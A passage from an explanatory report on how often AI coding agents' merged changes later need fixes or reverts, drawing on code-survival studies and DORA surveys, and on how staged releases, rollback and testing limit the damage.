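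It was hard to tell which changes would need a fix when they were merged, but the number of commits was one useful sign. Among changes in the same project that touched a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of a later fix. If an agent needed many attempts to finish a job, it makes sense to review the result even if all the tests pass.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, later changes replaced lines written by agents and by people at similar rates, but bug fixes replaced agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. The absolute difference was small after 180 days, when bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

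Evidence on reverts, where a team undoes a change completely, is weaker. Xia and Miller estimated that agents' lines were reverted at a 42% higher rate than people's, but the uncertainty ranged from 43% lower to 3.5 times as high. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study that found more reverts for Devin, a highly autonomous coding agent, than for people.

Even the 49% figure is less certain than it looks. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed 854,139 lines of code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, using 88 combinations of reasonable methods. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Whether Devin's code did so depended on the statistical method. When they applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each later change. Long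 survival is also ambiguous, since people may leave code alone because it works or because they do not understand it.

Faros AI reports much worse results at companies, with 54% more bugs per developer and 243% more incidents per pull request in its 2026 data as AI use grew. Other changes at the same companies may have contributed to those increases. Most of the open-source changes in these studies date from 2025, so current agents may well need fewer fixes.

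### Gradual release and rollback

Tests and reviews reduce the number of errors that are released. A team can limit the damage from those that remain by releasing a change to a few users first, or by rolling it back (returning to the previous version).

The billing company could send 200 invoices from the refactored code, wait, and then send the other 19,800. If 5% were wrong, the first batch would contain about ten bad invoices, which would cost $300 to correct, compared with $30,000 if all 20,000 had gone out at once. This only works if somebody notices the errors before the rest are sent. Overcharged customers will probably complain, but undercharged ones may not, so the company should also compare the 200 invoices with the old code's results.

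A small first batch will usually miss rare faults. If one invoice in 2,000 were wrong, a batch of 200 would have less than a 10% chance of including a faulty one. At the same $30 per faulty invoice, a full month of that fault would cost about $300, so missing it would matter little unless the affected customers were unusually important.

The length of the wait matters too. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. Somebody has to notice a fault before fixing it, so a week's wait would have revealed at least half of those faults. An hour's wait would mainly reveal crashes.

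Rolling back restores the old code but doesn't undo everything the new code has done. The company would still have to correct any wrong invoices the new code had sent. If the new code had saved customer records in a different format, the old code might not be able to read them. It is worth testing the rollback on a copy of the data before the release, because the estimated harm from an error depends on how well the rollback works.

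The best available survey only partly supports relying on rollback. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. People who used AI more reported less stability, with more releases that needed urgent repair and more unplanned releases after incidents. Frequent use of rollback strengthened the association between AI use and team performance, but it did not directly reduce instability, as one would expect, because a rollback shortens a failure that has already happened. Working in small batches was associated with better product performance among people who used AI, and small changes are also easier to review and undo.

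A slightly higher failure rate can be expensive. DORA (2026) expects most organizations' productivity and stability to fall temporarily when they adopt AI. In its sample calculation, the share of releases that fail rises from 5% to 6%, which adds $344,000 in downtime costs, according to InfoQ (2026). That increase is a planning assumption, so a company would need to substitute its own figures.

### Do well-tested projects have better results?

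If tests determine what a team can safely delegate, agents' changes should cause fewer problems in well-tested projects. No study appears to have isolated that effect. A direct experiment would give the same agents the same tasks in two copies of a project, one with strong tests and one with weak tests, then count the faults that reached users from each.

For each of 177 projects, Xia and Miller estimated how often later changes replaced lines of code written by agents, relative to lines written by people. They then tested whether six project characteristics predicted the difference. The only statistically significant predictor was the share of pull requests that the project merged without review. Each increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with an increase of about 6% in the relative rate at which agents' lines were replaced. Projects that skip reviews may be careless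 in other ways too, so this does not prove that the lack of review caused the increase.

The study's measure of testing, the share of changed files that were tests, had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against the importance of tests, because the measure reflects how often people edit test files, not what the tests would catch. A project with an excellent test suite that rarely changes could score low. All six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

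The DORA survey doesn't settle the question either. Google Cloud (2025) presents it as confirming a theory that more changes lead to instability without safeguards such as strong automated testing. The theory is plausible, but the seven practices that DORA found to amplify the benefits of AI include small batches and good version control, not automated testing. Those results therefore don't show whether automated testing prevents the instability.

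A large team could collect better evidence from its own work by recording each merged agent change's diff coverage and mutation score, and whether it needed a fix within 30 days. If 3% of changes needed fixes in well-tested modules and 6% in poorly tested ones, the team would need about 750 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team should also compare similar kinds of work, because a new discount rule is more likely to need a fix than a library upgrade, however good the tests are.
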